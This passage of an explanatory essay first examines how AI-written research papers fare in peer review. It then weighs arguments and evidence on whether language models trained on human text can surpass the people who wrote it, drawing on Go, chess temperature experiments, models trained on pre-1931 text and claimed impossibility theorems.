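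An accepted paper is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tried, because papers are cheap to generate and nobody has to report the failures. Kirgis and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring their own method. Sakana AI reported its test more fully than most, naming its one venue and disclosing all three outcomes. In 2025 the main ACL conference, which has a much higher standard than a workshop, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system built by the start-up Intology. But people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and this account comes from Intology itself. The acceptance shows that a system with some human help can produce a paper that passes review at a leading conference, but not how many attempts that takes.

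To provide convincing evidence, a developer would have to announce the number of submissions in advance, let the system choose them and publish every decision. Even then, someone would need to repeat the experiments, since reviewers rarely do. Mathematical manuscripts with a Lean proof have an advantage because referees can concentrate on whether the result matters.

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, was about to reject ten papers without review and invited their authors to talk about them. Seven took part. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). Because Shah chose papers he already planned to reject, the interviews don't measure how common the problem is, but they do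 show that editors can no longer assume people understand the papers they put their names on.

When authors save time by using AI, editors spend it on such checks. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the text themselves because, they explain, submitting AI text passes the work of verifying it to the reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

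### Bad writing or bad research?

The rejected papers had faults of both kinds, and only some would disappear in the hands of a better writer:

| Fault | Where it appeared | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, heavily hedged prose | Both NeurIPS questions | Rewriting |
| Text over the page limit | Both NeurIPS questions | Cutting |
| Text that contradicts the results | Papers written from a summary of finished research | Checking the text against the results |
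| A general claim from six failed attempts | Unfamiliar data | A narrower claim, though a less interesting one |
| Hand-picked traits and little data | Personas | New experiments |
| Giving up on good ideas too early | Both NeurIPS questions | Better research decisions |

The third row comes from *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which separates writing from research by giving a model an overview of finished work and asking it only to write the paper. The evaluation examines 97 serious contradictions in papers by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So models make mistakes even when someone else has done the research, but a careful co-author could find and correct these mistakes.

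The faults lower in the table were a bigger reason the papers failed in Kirgis and colleagues' test. The agents had already rewritten both papers for readability before the experts saw them, and even a perfectly clear account of the experiments would still have left both questions unanswered. The agents treated research faults as writing faults. When a reviewer told them that the evidence was too thin, they softened the wording without improving the evidence.

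## Can a model trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it?

It can in some respects. A chess model trained only on the games of weak players has earned a higher rating than any of those players, and language models have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. But those language models learned from much more than human text, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

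### The case for an imitation limit

The best-known statement of the imitation limit is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people understand and so are not in any existing text.

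Silver and Sutton think human raters also limit what a model can learn. If an expert decides which answer is better before anyone has tried either, the model can't learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see. They would rather reward a model for measured results. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate instead of from a trainer's opinion of its advice.

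"Welcome to the Era of Experience" imagines AIs trained on human reasoning from earlier times. An AI trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People left each way of thinking behind by testing ideas against the world. The paper argues that a model that can't do so will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

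Sutton was blunter in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long made the related argument that little of the world gets into text. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received as text. This is a serious point about robots and everyday physical sense, but it matters less for mathematics, which people do mostly in writing.

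The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because human text includes measurements as well as opinions. Johannes Kepler worked out his three laws of planetary motion from positions that another astronomer, Tycho Brahe, had recorded over about twenty years. A good enough reader could work out the laws from Tycho's tables, although Tycho didn't know them. Kepler needed someone to have observed the planets, but he didn't have to do it himself.

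### What Go shows

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it beat the 2016 version 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network purely on human games, which predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was far worse at winning.

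This is good evidence that predicting people and playing well are different skills, but not that human data limits a program to human level. Another version, AlphaGo Master, also started from human games, and it won 60 consecutive online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, so human data may have made Master somewhat weaker, though the two programs also differed in other ways.

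The comparison with language models fails because Go is unusually easy to practise. A computer can play millions of games at almost no cost beyond electricity, and the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs trained this way never progressed to open-ended problems, where it is much less clear what to reward.

A program can also learn Go by starting from random moves, because one side still wins. A language model that picked tokens at random would almost never earn a reward, so it needs human text to reach the point where some attempts succeed. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early success of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

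### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

A model can need to be more capable than the writers whose text it predicts, as *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains. Suppose that a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that has read only "8633" must factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes had several hundred digits, a computer could still multiply them in a moment, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

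Scientific papers are a more useful example. Researchers report what they saw in a results section, but a model that has read only the methods has to work out what would happen. Some of what people write is a record of the world, so Sutton draws too sharp a distinction between predicting people and predicting the world.

Yudkowsky also claims that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. A commenter objected that being a human has no fixed difficulty, because a smarter person can always do it better. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that prediction training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

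But a reward for improving doesn't guarantee that the model improves. Suppose one token in a million completes a hard factorisation, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 100,000. Learning to factorise perfectly would lower the loss on each of those tokens by ln(100,000), or about 11.5, but would lower the average loss by only about 0.00001. Training therefore favours this skill very weakly, and a model of limited size will learn more common patterns first.

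Being better than people at prediction also doesn't make a model better than people at anything else. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people guess the next token less accurately than even small language models of the time, which were poor at most other tasks. A model that perfectly predicted a confused student's homework would make the student's mistakes if asked to continue it. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing someone less intelligent than herself. For the model to be useful, someone has to get it to stop imitating the student.

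### Averaging out individual mistakes

Changing how a model chooses its output is one way to help it surpass the people who wrote its training text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability it predicts for that token. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most likely one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect in chess (*Transcendence*, 2024). They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The models were given only the moves as plain text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels.

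With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Zhang and colleagues infer that it mainly avoided blunders at decisive moments. Weak players often play reasonably until one bad move loses the game, and different players blunder in different ways.

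Suppose a question has three possible answers, and each expert picks the right one 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 30 per cent of the time. A model that imitates the experts perfectly learns those percentages. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it is right 40 per cent of the time, like the experts, but if it always picks the most likely answer, it is right every time.

Now suppose the experts are still right 40 per cent of the time but all make the same mistake in the other 60 per cent. To apply a temperature, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The model's chance of being right becomes:

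| Temperature | Errors split 30–30 | All errors the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same setting makes the model perfect in one case and always wrong in the other. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if every expert contributes equally to the data, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert, because its average score is the mean of the experts' average scores.

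Shared errors may explain why Zhang and colleagues' third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass its data. They suggest that random mistakes roughly account for the gap between 1,000-rated and 1,500-rated players, but not for the gap between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They also say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

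Averaging can make a model more reliable than any individual expert, but it can't correct errors shared by an entire field, and in science those errors matter most. In 1900, nearly every physicist would have said that time passes at the same rate for everyone, so a model that picked the most likely answer would have repeated the mistake with great confidence.

### Combining what different people know

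A model can also surpass every individual by pooling their knowledge. Suppose a chemist always answers chemistry questions correctly and guesses among four options on history, while a historian does the reverse. Each is right 62.5 per cent of the time across both subjects. If both answer every question, the right answer gets an average probability of 62.5 per cent and each wrong one 12.5 per cent, so a model trained on their answers can get everything right by picking the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires people to guess randomly outside their own fields. A popular misconception would violate that requirement.

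A prompt that resembles a chemistry journal can bring out the chemist's answer from a real model, an advantage the example leaves out. Results on GPQA, a test of specialist science questions, suggest that pooling many experts' knowledge works. Leading models correctly answer most of its questions across three sciences, whereas skilled people did poorly outside their own fields.

Combining texts can also produce knowledge that none of the writers had. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment based on his reading alone. Testing the idea required a clinical trial, and a small one later supported it.

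Even a single text can imply more than its author believes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of Albert Einstein, who found in 1917 that his equations of general relativity did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term to make one possible. The Russian mathematician Alexander Friedmann later worked out expanding solutions from Einstein's published theory. Then, in 1929, Edwin Hubble's measurements showed that distant galaxies are moving away from us, as the original equations had allowed.

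These cases show that text contains more than people already know, but not that a language model will find the implications. Swanson and Friedmann had to decide where to look and then do a lot of careful reasoning, and imitation may not teach a model to do either.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks a model trained on human text doesn't surpass the people who wrote it. He compares current models to a top student who can answer every question, but says science needs a less obedient student who asks the questions everyone else has missed. The models' performance on mathematics in 2026 weakens this criticism but doesn't refute it, because people chose nearly all of the famous problems that models solved.

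### Starting from human text and leaving it behind

Patel suggested to Sutton in their interview that researchers could compromise by pretraining a model on human text until it gets some answers right, then letting it learn from experience. Sutton rejected this. He granted that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the human approach and then lose to those who use methods that scale better.

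In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) responded to Sutton by arguing that imitation can help a model learn from the truth later, much as fossil fuels helped build a civilisation that need not depend on them forever. He also expects that if language models reach human-level general intelligence first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision.

The evidence favours Patel, at least where a program can check the answer. AlphaGo Master and AlphaProof both began with human examples and went well beyond them. Language models that first learned from human text have since settled open conjectures. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes rare successes more common, but in either case a search that starts from human knowledge can find something nobody knew.

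Sutton's position allows for this. He told Patel that "the math problems are different", because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that success in mathematics is weak evidence on whether he is right about medicine or engineering.

Silver and Sutton's argument about raters needs correcting, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, just as a student can follow a proof that took a mathematician years to find. Human ratings therefore limit a model to answers that raters can recognise as good, which may be much better than any they could write.

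Even so, people don't always recognize work that is better than their own. In the second game of its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human expert would choose about once in 10,000 times. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. If AlphaGo had been trained on their first impressions of each move, it might have learned to avoid this one. It could learn to value the move because it was rewarded for winning games.

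### Models that have never read about the modern world

One way to test what text alone makes possible is to train a model only on text written before a certain date and see whether it makes a later discovery. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed giving a model everything known in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers have to train a new model for such a test because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is an earlier year doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

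In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a general computing machine, but they report no results from such a test.

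The researchers did report a smaller test of whether a model could go beyond its training text. The model had never read about digital computers, so they showed it a few programs in Python and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. In one case it saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better. The models trained on historical text improved slowly as they got larger.

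The model is too weak for its failures to reveal much about a ceiling. Its training took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and nobody expects GPT-3 to discover general relativity either. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of older text and compared several historical models with two modern ones. ARC-Easy asks school science questions, and HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a passage:

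| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie had eight times as many parameters as a model from 2019 but was only slightly better. Some of the questions are unfair to a model with a 1930 cutoff, but when Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a model of the same design trained on web text only halved. Poor scans are another handicap. For the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions, or 70 per cent after simple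 cleaning.

A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge can enter the training data. Old books have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. The standard GPT-1900 base model "includes some post-1900 data", according to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version that its developer trained separately to avoid the problem. Later knowledge can also enter during chat training, where Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues instead built each of TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the historical passage it was based on.

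Researchers check for leaks by measuring how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. Later events are more surprising to both talkie and TypewriterLM. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, found that surprise rose gradually, starting before the nominal cutoff. Surprise also rose in models of older text with no 1840 cutoff. Rising surprise is therefore consistent with a clean cutoff but doesn't establish one.

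*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names the project Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, but no historical model is publicly known to have convincingly rediscovered relativity. Such a rediscovery is hard to establish because the person running the test knows the answer and can easily choose just the observations that point towards it. A fair test would have to fix the prompts in advance and report every wrong theory the model proposed.

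Artificial worlds avoid the problem of weak models, because researchers can give a current model physical laws that can't have been in its training data. In our solar system, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, so a planet four times as far out as the Earth takes eight years to orbit. In a world where the fourth power replaced the cube, it would take sixteen. A model that recited Kepler's law instead of learning from the invented world's data would still answer eight. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses invented worlds to test separate steps of scientific reasoning, such as finding a regularity and stating it in a form that others can apply. Such tests are useful, but their designers have already decided what there is to discover.

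### Claimed proofs of a limit

Some researchers claim that mathematics limits how capable language models can become. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several theorems showing that every language model must sometimes give false answers, whatever its size or training.

The best-known argument, called diagonalization, starts by listing all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as whatever model 1 doesn't say, the correct answer to question 2 as whatever model 2 doesn't say, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The reasoning is valid, but it applies equally to a list of people. It also doesn't produce a question that no model can answer. The rule for the correct answers is computable, so some program gets them all right, though that program isn't on the list.

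Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model must fail infinitely often, but their proof contains a small error. They try to return to each model repeatedly by taking the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof reaches each model only once. Going through model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on easily fixes this. The theorem can still be proved this way, but it applies to people as much as the original argument does.

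Another theorem uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, and people have no known method that always works either. The theorem assumes that the model must answer yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid false answers by saying so when it can't settle a case, as a careful person would.

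The remaining results concern memory. Like a human brain, a model of finite size can't store unlimited arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, and has to see each one before it can know it. The theorem also appears to overstate the difficulty, since the number of examples it requires grows without limit as the permitted error rate approaches zero. If there are 1,000 yes-or-no facts and each example correctly states one of them at random, about 9,900 examples will cover them all with 95 per cent probability, and a model that memorised those examples would make no errors.

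Mohsin and colleagues also describe weaknesses that affect models more than people, such as poor use of very long documents. These depend on how developers currently build and train models, so better designs could reduce them. None of the theorems limits models to human-level performance. A model could make infinitely many mistakes, as the theorems require, and still make them far less often than any expert.

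### Which limits survive

By the evidence of 2026, AI trained on human text can surpass the people who wrote it in two ways. A model can know more than any single person, as its scores across the sciences show. A system that starts from human text can also discover things that no person knew. The clearest case is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried for decades to prove or refute.

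Human judgement still limits how good a model can become when people's opinions are its only reward. This may help explain why models are much better at proofs than at literature reviews. A developer can raise the limit by finding better judges, but removing it requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on opinion.

Another restriction is that reasoning alone can't establish some facts about the physical world. Einstein's equations allowed several kinds of universe, and a reader in 1917 could not have worked out which one we live in without measurements of galaxies. A model that can run or request experiments could get past this restriction, but it would then be learning from the world, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

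Their narrowest claim, that imitation alone can't produce broadly superhuman ability, remains untested. The models that solved open problems had also learned by trial and error, and they used long searches and often automatic checks. Even a frontier model that has only been pretrained no longer imitates only people, because developers add text by earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning to its pretraining data. The historical base models come closest to learning from human writing alone, but so far they can barely write a line of Python.
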